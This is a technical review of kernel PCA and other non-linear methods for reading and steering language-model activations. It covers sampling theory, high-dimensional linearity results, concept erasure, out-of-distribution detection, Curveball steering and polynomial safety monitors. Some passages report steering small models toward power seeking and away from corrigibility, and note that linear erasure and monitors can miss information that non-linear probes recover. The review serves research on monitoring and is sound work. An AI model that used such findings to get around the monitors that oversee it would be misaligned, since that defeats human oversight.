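The polynomial kernel (x·y)ᵖ corresponds to a map whose coordinates are all products of p coordinates of x. For two-dimensional activations and p = 2, the map is (x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂). With 256 inputs and p = 5, the kernel space has about 10 billion dimensions, but computing the kernel takes only one inner product and one power. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, p = 2 already gives 8.4 million dimensions. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) equals 1 when the two activations coincide and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Its kernel space has infinitely many dimensions.

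### What is optimal, and where

Schölkopf and colleagues point out that kernel PCA inherits the Eckart–Young guarantee because it is ordinary PCA in kernel space. The guarantee covers variance and reconstruction error in that space, not in activation space.

Kernel PCA can separate the two classes of XOR points from the previous section, although no direction in activation space does. All four points have x₁² = x₂² = 1, so under the kernel (x·y)² the only coordinate that varies is √2x₁x₂, which is the XOR label multiplied by a constant. The first kernel principal component therefore captures this coordinate and explains 100% of the variance.

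But the property of interest doesn't always come first. Suppose activations are evenly spread around two circles centred on the origin, half on a circle of radius 1 and half on one of radius 3. Ordinary PCA finds a variance of 2.5 in every direction, and no straight line separates the circles. With the kernel (x·y)², an activation at radius r and angle θ has three uncorrelated coordinates in kernel space:

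| Coordinate | In terms of radius and angle | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| (x₁² − x₂²)/√2 | r² cos(2θ)/√2 | 10.25 |
| √2x₁x₂ | r² sin(2θ)/√2 | 10.25 |
| (x₁² + x₂²)/√2 | r²/√2 | 8 |

The third coordinate separates the circles perfectly, but a plot of the first two components would show two rings again. This is true for any radii a and b, because the radial variance, (b² − a²)²/8, is always smaller than each angular variance, (a⁴ + b⁴)/8. The kernel represents the radius along a straight direction, but PCA still ranks directions by variance, which depends on both the kernel and the data.

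### How well the components fit new activations

In 2002, Shawe-Taylor and Williams, in *The Stability of Kernel Principal Components Analysis*, bounded how much worse the components fit new data than the sample they came from. With high probability, the average squared distance from a new mapped activation to the span of the first q components is at most the sum of three terms:

- the corresponding average in the sample;
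- a term proportional to √(q/n), multiplied by the typical size of k(x, x);
- a term that shrinks roughly as √(log n / n), multiplied by the largest possible k(x, x).

The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the bound. For the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) is always 1, so each mapped activation has a squared length of 1. With 100 components and 10,000 activations, the second term is about 0.1 before constants, or a tenth of that squared length.

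Shawe-Taylor, Williams and colleagues (2005), in *On the Eigenspectrum of the Gram Matrix*, conclude that kernel PCA can perform well even in a very high-dimensional kernel space if the sample eigenvalues fall quickly enough. If they fall slowly, the first term of the bound stays large, so the bound allows a poor fit. Blanchard, Bousquet and Zwald (2007) tightened the bounds in *Statistical Properties of Kernel Principal Component Analysis*. According to *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Kernel PCA* (2020), the rates of the 2007 bounds depend on the spectrum of the covariance in kernel space, and some are faster than the earlier rates.

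These results concern reconstruction, which can be accurate even if individual components are unstable. Zwald and Blanchard, in *On the Convergence of Eigenspaces in Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, study how close the subspaces estimated from a sample are to the true ones. As in ordinary PCA, components with similar variances are unstable. In the two-circle example, the variances are close enough that a small sample could mix all three components.

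### Getting back to an activation

Reading a property requires only the score, which kernel PCA computes exactly for any new activation. Steering requires an activation to put into the model, and a point in kernel space may not correspond to one, which is known as the pre-image problem.

In the two-circle example, the mapped activations lie on a cone in three dimensions, where the radial coordinate equals the length of the angular part. If a researcher takes an activation on the inner circle and adds the radial difference between the circles, 8/√2, without changing the angular coordinates, the result has a radial coordinate of 9/√2 but an angular part of length 1/√2. This point is off the cone, so no activation maps to it. The nearest point on the cone belongs to an activation with a radius of √5, or about 2.24, so the steered activation ends up between the circles. The steered activation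 also isn't unique, because x and −x map to the same point.

Schölkopf and colleagues suggest two approximations. One uses gradient descent to find activations whose images are close to the desired point, with a distance that depends only on kernel values. The other trains a regression to predict activations from their kernel PCA scores. In 1999 Sebastian Mika and colleagues gave a method for the Gaussian kernel that repeatedly replaces a guess with a weighted average of the training activations. It can stop at a poor local solution, but the result stays within the span of the training data, which could help with steering by limiting how far the new activation can move from that data.

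### When a smooth kernel becomes linear

The sampling bounds hold in any dimension, but they don't promise that the components are non-linear. El Karoui (2010), in *The Spectrum of Kernel Random Matrices*, proved that in high dimension they may not be. The theorem covers kernels of the form f(x·y/d) and assumes that:

- the number of activations n and the dimension d grow together, with their ratio bounded;
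- each activation is Σ^(1/2)y, where the coordinates of y are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and slightly more than four finite moments;
- the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix Σ stays bounded, and the average variance per coordinate, τ = trace(Σ)/d, approaches a limit;
- f is smooth near 0 and near that limit.

The kernel matrix then approaches

K ≈ c·11ᵀ + f′(0)·XXᵀ/d + v·I,

where 11ᵀ is the matrix of ones, X has the activations as rows, and I is the identity matrix. The number c is close to f(0), and v = f(τ) − f(0) − f′(0)τ. Centring removes the first term. The second is the Gram matrix of ordinary PCA, multiplied by a constant. The third adds the same amount to every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors alone. Kernel PCA therefore returns the components of ordinary PCA, along with their sampling errors, including the spread of noise eigenvalues that the Marchenko–Pastur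 law describes.

This happens because independent vectors in high dimension are nearly orthogonal. If the 4,096 coordinates are independent with variance 1, then t = x·y/d is typically about 1/64 in size for two different activations. For f(t) = (1 + t)² = 1 + 2t + t², the linear term is about 0.03 and the quadratic term about 0.0002. Only the diagonal entries of the kernel matrix are far from the linear approximation, because they compare each activation with itself and t is close to 1.

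El Karoui proves that these small entries don't add up to a large effect, even across a large matrix. With 4,096 activations, the linear part of the example has eigenvalues up to about 8, and the diagonal term adds 1. After centring removes their average, the quadratic entries contribute only about 0.04. The kernel (x·y/d)² has zero slope at zero, so it has no linear term. After centring, its matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, so all components have nearly the same variance.

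A similar theorem covers kernels that depend on distance, such as the Gaussian, if the coordinates have slightly more than five finite moments. In the same example, the squared distance between two activations is about 8,192, with a standard deviation of 181. With σ = 64, almost every off-diagonal entry of the kernel matrix is within a few per cent of 0.37. After centring, the matrix still contains one non-linear quantity, how far each activation's squared length is from the average, but in this example it is too weak to stand out from the noise.

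Narrowing the Gaussian kernel's bandwidth doesn't help. For differences of 181 in squared distance to matter, 2σ² would have to be about 181, but a typical off-diagonal entry would then be exp(−45), which is effectively zero, so under the kernel each activation would resemble only itself. El Karoui shows that without scaling by dimension, the Gaussian kernel matrix approaches the identity extremely fast.

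El Karoui extends the linear result to some distributions without independent coordinates, including the uniform distribution on certain high-dimensional curved surfaces. This extension describes only the overall histogram of eigenvalues, so it could miss a few informative components. In El Karoui's limited simulations, the results agreed well with the theory at several tens of dimensions and about five times as many samples, so the linear regime does not require thousands of dimensions.

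### What it costs to find curvature in noise

If the two circles lie in a 4,096-dimensional space where the other 4,094 coordinates are noise with variance 1, ordinary PCA finds the plane of the circles easily. The variance in that plane is 2.5, so θ = 1.5 in the spiked model, and the threshold is about 1,800 activations.

The kernel (x·y)² needs far more activations. Its map has 8.4 million coordinates, and nearly all of them are noise products with variance 2. The radius has variance 8, so θ is 3 relative to that noise. The same threshold gives 8.4 million divided by 9, or about 930,000 activations. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it treats the products as independent coordinates, but it explains why a kernel can fail in high dimension on a pattern that is obvious in two dimensions.

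A researcher can mostly avoid this problem by running ordinary PCA first and applying kernel PCA to a few of the resulting scores. With 40,960 activations, the plane estimated by ordinary PCA is close to the true one, and kernel PCA within it would recover the radius almost as well as in the noiseless example. This works only if the curved structure lies in directions of high variance, because the first step removes the other directions.

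### Ways out of the linear regime

One exception is data with few effective dimensions. For centred activations, the typical cosine between two independent samples is approximately √(Σλⱼ²)/Σλⱼ, where the λⱼ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. In 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.016 for isotropic noise and 0.14 for the decaying spectrum 1, 1/2, 1/3, .... If one component holds 70% of the variance, the typical cosine is at least 0.7. The larger the cosine, the more the kernel's curvature matters. When the dimension is fixed and the number of samples grows, classical results apply instead, and the sample components approach those of a non-linear problem.

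A second exception is a low-dimensional signal with moderate noise. *On Information Plus Noise Kernel Random Matrices* (El Karoui, 2010) assumes that each activation is a signal plus noise, where the noise is spread over many dimensions and its squared length stays comparable to the signal's. Kernels based on inner products then behave as if the noise were absent, while kernels based on distance behave as if the squared distance between every pair had increased by 2ν, where ν is the noise's expected squared length. For the Gaussian kernel, this multiplies all off-diagonal entries by exp(−ν/σ²), which preserves their relative sizes. If the amount of noise varies between activations, the result for distance kernels is harder to interpret.

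This exception doesn't apply to the noisy two-circle example, where the noise has a squared length of about 4,096 and the signal has a squared length of 1 or 9. But if each data point were the mean of 1,200 activations with independent noise, the noise's squared length would fall to about 3.4. Studies that run PCA on averages, such as those of characters, emotions or character counts, are therefore much better candidates for kernel PCA than studies that use single tokens.

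Changing the scaling of the kernel is of limited help. *The Spectrum of Random Inner-product Kernel Matrices* (Cheng and Singer, 2012) studies kernels that apply the non-linear function to inner products of typical size 1 instead of 1/64, and includes functions that jump at zero. The non-linear part then affects the spectrum, but the data are pure noise, so they contain no structure to detect. *The Spectral Norm of Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices* (Fan and Montanari, 2015) shows that the non-linear part spreads the eigenvalues as adding a matrix of independent random entries would.

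Kernel PCA can also create false signals. In Fan and Montanari's simulation with 10,000 points of pure noise in 1,000 dimensions, two eigenvalues stood clearly outside the rest because the kernel function was not odd (an odd function satisfies f(−t) = −f(t)). A researcher could have mistaken these outliers for structure in the data.

### Which regime do activations fall in?

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point's position within it. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even if it bends through six dimensions, as the curve for character counts does. A common estimator, which Elena Facco and colleagues published in 2017, compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. If μ is the second distance divided by the first, the average of ln μ is 1/D for data of intrinsic dimension D, so in 50 dimensions the second neighbour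 is typically about 2% further away than the first.

Published estimates of the intrinsic dimension of language models' activations are far below the number of coordinates. In 2024 Emily Cheng and colleagues found that it was on the order of tens in several models, rising to a peak before or around the middle layers and then falling. Liu and colleagues estimated about three in their study of false refusals, but that figure may partly reflect differences between the layers they pooled.

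An intrinsic dimension of three would put kernel PCA well within the non-linear regime, but fifty is borderline. Independent points spread evenly over 50 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.14, and El Karoui's simulations were already close to linear at a similar size. But 50 coordinates have only 1,275 distinct pairwise products, so finding a quadratic pattern would take thousands of activations instead of a million.

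These estimates don't settle the question, because a surface with 50 intrinsic dimensions can bend through hundreds of other dimensions. Such bending would fit Delisle and Tan's finding that 64 components beyond the dominant one still leave much of the variance unexplained. Nearest-neighbour estimates also tend to be too low when the true dimension is high and the sample is small.

As a more direct check, El Karoui recommends plotting the squared lengths of the data vectors and the inner products between them, both divided by d. If the lengths cluster around one value and the inner products around zero, the data match the geometry behind the linear result. Unfiltered activations often fail this check because of massive activations. Even then, a kernel may not find anything interesting, since the main non-linear quantity may be vector length. Pooled tokens with the massive activations removed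 are more likely to be close to the linear regime than averaged or tightly controlled prompts.

### Choosing the kernel and the bandwidth

Even in two dimensions, the bandwidth can determine whether kernel PCA ranks the relevant property first. The table shows where the radius ranks in the noiseless two-circle example with unlimited data.

| Kernel | Rank of the radius | Share of variance in kernel space |
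|---|---|---|
| (x·y)² | 3 | 28% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.2 | 9 | 3% |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 1 | 16% |
| Gaussian, σ = 2.7 | 3 | 14% |
| Gaussian, σ = 10 | 3 | 2% |

With a very small σ, the kernel compares only close neighbours, and the leading components divide the inner circle into arcs. With a very large σ, the kernel is almost linear over the range of the data, and the first two components are essentially those of ordinary PCA. A common rule of thumb sets σ to the median distance between points, which is about 2.7 here. With that value, the component that captures the radius ranks third.

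Explained variance can't identify the best kernel, because each kernel measures it in a different space. The radius has its largest share of the variance under (x·y)², where it ranks last. Schölkopf and colleagues leave the choice of kernel as an open problem. They could compare kernels in their own experiment because the images were labeled. They computed components from 3,000 images of handwritten digits with 256 pixels each, then trained a linear classifier on the scores. The table gives the percentage of test images that the classifier got wrong.

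| Components | Degree 1 (ordinary PCA) | Degree 3 | Degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 9.6 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| 256 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| 2,048 | not possible | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Most of the improvement required hundreds of components. With 32, most polynomial kernels were only slightly better than ordinary PCA, and the degree-7 kernel was worse, with an error rate of 10.8%. The information that helps a classifier was therefore spread across many components, so a safety researcher who inspects only the first few may miss much of it. Researchers can still use a small labelled sample to select a kernel, as long as they test the result on a separate sample.

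Massive activations also affect some kernels more than others. A polynomial kernel of degree 2 squares their coordinates, which makes them dominate the variance even more. The Gaussian kernel limits their dominance because it maps every activation to a vector of length 1. In the earlier example, where one token in 128 had a value of 2,600 in one coordinate, that coordinate held 98% of the variance. With a Gaussian kernel and σ at the median distance of 45, the difference between those tokens and the rest would hold only about 2% of the variance in kernel space. That difference would probably still be the first component, because the remaining variance is spread over so many others.

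### The cost of an n-by-n matrix

The covariance matrix of ordinary PCA has d² entries, regardless of the number of activations n. For d = 4,096, it takes about 134 megabytes at eight bytes per entry. The kernel matrix has n² entries, so it would take about 35 gigabytes for the 65,705 activations that Delisle and Tan collected from Pythia-160M, and 200 terabytes for their five million Wikipedia tokens. A full eigendecomposition of the kernel matrix takes time proportional to n³, though finding only the leading components is faster.

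Schölkopf and colleagues handled this by computing the matrix from a subset of the data, as they did with the 3,000 digits. Scoring a new activation still takes a lot of computation, because it has to be compared with every activation in that subset. A monitor based on 10,000 stored activations would need about 10,000 times as much computation per token as one based on a single direction. Schölkopf and colleagues suggest approximating each component with a smaller set of points, chosen to minimise the error in kernel space. This makes scoring faster but adds an approximation error that the sampling bounds don't cover.

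## What have kernel methods recovered that linear ones missed?

Kernel classifiers can recover information that linear methods miss, and the clearest evidence comes from attempts to erase a concept from a model's vectors. The evidence that kernels improve steering or safety monitoring is weaker. Gains over a good linear baseline are usually small, and most come from methods that learn from labels. Only two lines of work covered here use kernel PCA itself, one on detecting unfamiliar images and one on steering small language models.

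### Groups with the same mean

If two groups have the same mean, their difference in means is zero, however much they differ in other ways. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, explain what a kernel adds in this case. They score an activation x by its average similarity to a target group minus its average similarity to a source group:

Π(x) = average of k(x, b) over targets b − average of k(x, a) over sources a.

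With the linear kernel x·y, this score is the inner product of x and the difference in means, so it is zero for every x when the means are equal. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, the score is zero everywhere only if the two groups have the same distribution. Statisticians use the same comparison, called maximum mean discrepancy, to test whether two samples come from one distribution.

Suppose every source activation is at 0 on some coordinate, while half of the targets are at 2 and half at −2. The difference in means is zero, so the linear score is zero everywhere and gives no direction in which to move an activation. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, the score is −0.86 at 0 and 0.36 at either target cluster, and moving an activation uphill on this score takes it towards the nearer cluster.

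Ordinary PCA can also find this structure if other directions vary less, because the pooled data have a variance of 2 along the coordinate. The equal-means argument applies instead to differences in means and linear classifiers, which use labels but ignore differences in spread.

The Gaussian guarantee also doesn't specify how much data the method needs. Suppose the activations have 4,095 additional noise coordinates with variance 1, and σ is set to the median distance between activations, about 90, as Abdullaev and colleagues recommend. The score at 2 then exceeds the score at 0 by at most 0.0000002, compared with 1.2 in one dimension. By a rough calculation, the target group would need about seven million activations to distinguish a difference that small from chance error in the group's mean. This is the near-linear regime that El Karoui described, and a kernel method avoids it only if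 the activations vary along far fewer dimensions.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

Concept erasure tries to remove a property, such as gender, from a model's vectors while keeping the rest of their content. In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the groups being classified have the same mean vector. A successful linear eraser therefore leaves the groups with equal means, as in the example above, and a kernel classifier can test whether information about the property remains.

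In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tested whether a kernel classifier could recover gender after linear erasure, using BERT and GloVe, a set of word vectors. Linear classifiers could no longer predict gender, but a kernel classifier still did so with over 99% accuracy, so almost all of the information remained.

They then tried to erase gender in kernel space by training a classifier to predict gender from the mapped vectors while choosing a projection that makes the classifier fail. To keep the computation manageable, they approximated the kernel space with 1,024 reference points. Converting the result back into ordinary vectors runs into the pre-image problem, so they trained a small neural network to produce vectors whose images in kernel space lie close to the erased ones.

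Erasure hid gender from classifiers that used the same kernel, but not from those that used other kernels. The choice of kernel therefore determines which classifiers the erasure defends against. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2025) describes existing methods as still vulnerable to non-linear adversaries and proposes one that combines several kernels.

For safety, the results mean that a linear probe's failure is poor evidence that a model's activations lack a property, especially after someone has tried to remove it. They don't show that the model uses what remains, because a kernel classifier can predict gender from other information in the vectors. They also aren't evidence about kernel PCA, because both the erasure and the tests relied on gender labels, which kernel PCA doesn't use.

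### Detecting unfamiliar images

An image classifier can be confidently wrong about images unlike those it trained on, so researchers look for signs in its activations that an input is unfamiliar. One approach is to run PCA on activations from the training images, keep the leading components and measure how badly they reconstruct a new image's activations. A large error suggests an unfamiliar image. The method needs no examples of unfamiliar images, which suits safety problems nobody has seen yet.

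Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) found in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that kernel PCA with a cosine kernel, which divides the inner product of two activations by the product of their lengths, distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than ordinary PCA did. They also combined the cosine kernel with a Gaussian one. The Gaussian kernel alone did worse, and a two-dimensional plot of its mapped activations showed familiar and unfamiliar images mixed together.

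An activation's length can hide that it is unfamiliar. Suppose familiar activations lie within 10° of one axis and have lengths between 5 and 15, so the first component runs along that axis. A familiar activation of length 10 at 10° from the axis has a reconstruction error of 1.7. An unfamiliar one of length 2 at 40° has an error of 1.3, so it looks more familiar. If every activation is scaled to length 1 before PCA, the errors with one component become 0.01 and 0.23, and the unfamiliar activation stands out.

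A follow-up with the same main title, *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), traces the problem to centring. A detector can only subtract the mean of the familiar activations, because it has no unfamiliar ones to average. If activations in the two groups have very different lengths, this mean is far from the mean of the unfamiliar group. The cosine kernel brings the two means closer and makes the groups' reconstruction errors easier to separate.

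These results are direct evidence about kernel PCA but only partial evidence about curvature, because kernel PCA with a cosine kernel is identical to ordinary PCA on activations scaled to length 1. Researchers can therefore get the cosine kernel's part of the improvement without a kernel matrix, by scaling the activations before running ordinary PCA.

### Curveball steering

*Curveball Steering*, by Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), is the most direct test of kernel PCA on safety-related behaviour. They argue that activations lie on a curved surface, so adding a constant vector pushes them off it. Their method takes a straight step in kernel space, which corresponds to a curved path through activation space.

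#### Measuring the curvature

To look for curvature, Raval and colleagues trained several variational autoencoders on activations from one layer, separately for each concept. Such a network compresses an activation into a short code z, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the code. If J is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives at z, a small change dz in the code moves the rebuilt activation by a squared distance of

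dzᵀJᵀJ dz.

The length of a path between two codes is the sum of these small distances, and the geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path. Raval and colleagues divided the geodesic distance by the straight-line distance and averaged the ratio over 500 random pairs. They treat a ratio near 1 as a sign of flat geometry. For self-awareness, wealth seeking, power seeking and corrigibility, many pairs had much larger ratios, and the distribution of ratios differed between concepts.

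This ratio is a poor measure of curvature because its two distances have different units. The geodesic distance measures movement in activation space, while the straight-line distance measures movement in the code. If the decoder is x = 3z, activation space is flat but the ratio is 3. If the code is an angle θ and the decoder returns (cos θ, sin θ), the activations lie on a circle but the ratio is 1. Dividing the geodesic distance by the straight-line distance between the two activations would correct both errors.

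The result also depends on how the autoencoders' training turned out. Raval and colleagues average over several autoencoders, which lengthens paths through regions where the decoders disagree. Sparse data could therefore raise the ratio, and so could a decoder that stretches some regions more than others. The differences between concepts may reflect curvature, but the measurements don't separate it from these other effects.

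#### Steering in kernel space

The steering method has four steps:

1. Run kernel PCA on activations from contrasting examples, with the polynomial kernel (x·y + γ)ᵖ and p equal to 2 or 3. Keep 20 components.
2. Average the scores of examples with the behaviour and of those without it. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1, giving ẑ.
3. For each new token, compute the activation's 20 scores z and move them to z + αẑ, where α is the steering strength.
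4. Convert both sets of scores back to activation space with an approximate inverse g, and change the activation h by the difference:

h ← h + g(z + αẑ) − g(z).

Taking a difference in the last step preserves the part of h that the 20 components don't capture. Raval and colleagues describe two versions of g. One averages the training activations, giving the most weight to those with similar scores. The other predicts activations from scores by regression.

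The labels determine the steering direction, which is a difference in means in kernel space. Kernel PCA only supplies the coordinates. Raval and colleagues note that kernel PCA reduces to ordinary PCA when the degree p is 1. At higher degrees, the same step in kernel space can change different activations in different ways. On corrigibility data, the changes varied widely in size and their directions formed clusters. Some of this variation could come from the approximate inverse that maps kernel space back to activations, since it is also non-linear.

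Raval and colleagues first tested Curveball on artificial data, with two groups of points on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. It matched or beat linear steering at approaching the target group's mean in 73% of settings. On the smallest spheres, which curve most sharply, it also stayed about three times closer to the data than linear steering did. But a linear step of fixed length overshoots more as the sphere shrinks, whether or not a curved path would help. Curveball's inverse in these tests was also the weighted average, which keeps the result near the training data even when the step is far too large.

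#### Results on language models

The language-model tests used Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, which have about 1 and 4 billion parameters. For four behaviours, the models answered multiple-choice questions, and the score is the percentage-point increase in the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. For four traits, a language model rated free-form answers from 0 to 100, and the score is the average increase in rating.

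| Behaviour or trait | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

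Curveball had a larger effect than the linear method in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. In the eight trait comparisons, which used free-form answers, it did better in three, worse in four and the same in one. Its effect on rudeness in Llama was less than a third of the linear method's. The paper's claim that Curveball "consistently outperforms" therefore fits the multiple-choice results but not the free-form ones, which are closer to how people use these models.

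The linear baseline is a difference in means scaled to length 1, although the paper sometimes calls it PCA-based steering. Difference in means outperforms PCA in most published comparisons, but it may not have had a fair test on Phi. It moved each of the four behaviours by less than 3 points, but raised the four trait scores by 61 to 90 points. One possible reason is that the steps in the multiple-choice test were too small. Each multiple-choice score is the best across a range of strengths, α, but α measures distance in activation space for the linear method and in kernel space for the kernel method.

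Some of the trait scores are also questionable. An average increase of 100 points requires every unsteered answer to score 0 and every steered one to score 100, but the neutral answers in the training data scored 5 to 20. Trait scores don't measure whether a steered answer is still useful, either.

A better control would be the same procedure with p = 1, keeping the 20 components and the step that restores the rest of the activation. If that version performed equally well, the gain would come from restricting the change to a few components, and if it performed worse, from the polynomial terms.

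Raval and colleagues suggest a way to check when to use Curveball. In Llama, they correlated the size of Curveball's change to each activation with the distance between that activation and its partner from the other group. The correlation was 0.38 to 0.54 for the three behaviours where Curveball did better, −0.42 for corrigibility, where it did worse, and between 0 and 0.14 for the four traits. This pattern fits the Llama results, but corrigibility was Curveball's greatest success in Phi, so the check would at least need repeating for each model.

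The method also slows generation. Raval and colleagues fitted kernel PCA to at most 1,500–2,000 activations per concept, so scoring each new token takes up to about 2,000 times as much computation as projecting onto one direction, not counting the conversion back to activation space.

### Recursive feature machines

*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, uses a kernel to find better linear directions. Its recursive feature machine (RFM) learns from labelled activations by alternating between two steps.

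The first step is kernel regression, which predicts an activation's label from its similarity to the training activations. The similarity of x and z is

exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L),

where L is a bandwidth and the matrix M sets how much each direction counts towards distance. M starts as the identity matrix, so all directions initially count equally. The second step computes the gradient of the fitted predictor f at each training activation and replaces M with the average gradient outer product:

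M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

The next regression gives more weight to directions that strongly affect the prediction. After a few rounds, the leading eigenvectors of M serve as the concept's directions.

An RFM performs a kind of supervised PCA. PCA finds the leading eigenvectors of the average outer product of centred activations, whereas an RFM finds those of M, the average outer product of a predictor's gradients. A direction with huge variance but no relation to the label would dominate PCA and have almost no effect on M. If the predictor is linear, f(x) = w·x, every gradient equals w and the leading eigenvector is the regression direction. The kernel can therefore make a difference only when the gradient varies across activations.

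The four XOR points have the label x₁x₂. A predictor that learned this function exactly would have gradient (x₂, x₁), so M would be the identity within the plane and zero along every other coordinate. The RFM would then find the right plane among thousands of irrelevant coordinates, which a linear probe can't do. But M's two nonzero eigenvalues would be equal, so no direction in the plane stands out, and a threshold on one projection still can't separate the classes.

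#### Detection results

Beaglehole and colleagues tested RFMs on four hallucination benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B. On HaluEval, they trained detectors on question answering, then tested the resulting directions on a "general" set with other kinds of request. FAVA contains passages with and without errors, and HaluEval-Wild contains six types of query that tend to cause hallucinations. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last two rows show results from combining directions across all layers.

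| Method | HaluEval questions | HaluEval general | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, best layer | 91.6 | 82.0 | 63.9 | 70.2 |
| Linear regression, best layer | 92.0 | 78.6 | 62.6 | 68.6 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8 | 71.0 | 57.8 | 67.9 |
| LAT, best layer | 77.3 | 80.1 | 54.5 | – |
| RFM at each layer, combined by linear regression | 93.7 | 84.6 | 68.4 | 63.7 |
| Linear regression for both steps | 92.9 | 84.0 | 66.1 | 63.7 |

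On the original questions, logistic regression was the best single-layer method, and LAT, which uses PCA to find its direction, was far behind. On the general set, LAT beat logistic regression by 9 points, and the RFM beat both.

The kernel explains only part of the 11-point gap between the RFM and logistic regression on the general set. The LLM-Check method caught almost no hallucinations there but still scored 67%, because most examples were not hallucinations. Logistic regression also missed most of the hallucinations, possibly because its threshold no longer suited the data. Linear regression came within 3.4 points of the RFM. Combining layers helped more than the kernel did, raising linear regression by 5.4 points, and using RFMs at each layer added only another 0.6. On FAVA and HaluEval-Wild, the differences between the RFM and linear regression are smaller than the reported uncertainties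 of 3 to 6 points.

Results on the other benchmarks are just as mixed. Beaglehole and colleagues tested single-layer detectors on three models and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positive examples that the detector flags). On AgentHarm, which tests for harmful requests, the RFM scored 0.03 to 0.18 higher than linear regression. On ToxicChat, which tests for toxic prompts, it scored 0.05 to 0.08 lower in all three models. On TruthGen, which tests for untruthful answers, the two methods scored within 0.01 of each other.

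Beaglehole and colleagues steer models by adding the RFM's leading eigenvector at each layer, using the same vector for every input. This method got the best average ratings when they steered models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, a task where PCA produced no valid translation. All the methods did about equally well on translation between human languages. Beaglehole and colleagues interpret their results as further evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, because one fixed direction per layer was enough to produce such complex changes. The results therefore show that a kernel can improve the search for a linear direction, but they give little evidence that the concepts are curved.

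#### What repeated updates do

*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler recursive feature machine with a linear predictor. It assumes that the inputs vary equally in all directions and that only a few directions affect the labels. With unlimited data, the first update identifies the space of relevant directions exactly, and later updates only change how much weight each direction gets.

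Suppose one direction has a true effect of 1 on the labels and another has an effect of 0.1. With a moderate penalty on large weights (λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.0001 in their formula), the first fit shrinks these to 0.67 and 0.067. After two updates they are 0.53 and 0.003, so their ratio has grown from 10 to about 177. Repeated updates therefore concentrate the predictor on its strongest directions and can nearly eliminate a weak but real contribution.

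With n samples in d dimensions, the error in the learned matrix shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as much data. The error doesn't build up over the updates. By this measure, the 64 labelled prompts that Beaglehole and colleagues found sufficient for some concepts would be far too few in 4,096 dimensions. Those concepts probably produce strong shifts in activations that vary along few dimensions. The theorem doesn't cover that case, and it doesn't cover kernel predictors.

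### Polynomial safety monitors

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add non-linear terms to a linear probe directly, without a kernel matrix. Their truncated polynomial classifier scores an activation z by

w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ,

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. Each further degree projects the activation onto 64 learned directions, raises the projections to the power k and adds them with learned weights λₖᵣ. Two squared projections are enough for XOR, because x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4.

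A polynomial kernel of degree 2 uses the same products of coordinates as this classifier, but kernel PCA ranks combinations of them by variance, while the classifier learns its 64 directions from the labels. Using only 64 directions also keeps the classifier small. The activations of Gemma 3 27B have 5,376 coordinates and about 14.5 million distinct pairwise products, but the second-degree term has only 344,128 parameters.

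Oldfield and colleagues train their polynomial one degree at a time and freeze the earlier terms, so a developer can stop at any degree and still have a working monitor. In a cascade, the monitor computes the linear score first and adds higher-degree terms only while the prediction is still uncertain.

They trained the classifiers on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial. It has 86,800 training examples and 1,700 test examples. Each prompt's activation is the average over its tokens. The table gives F1 on the test set, in per cent. The bilinear probe has only second-degree terms.

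| Model | Linear | Bilinear | Small neural network | Polynomial, degree 5 | Gain over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B (base) | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

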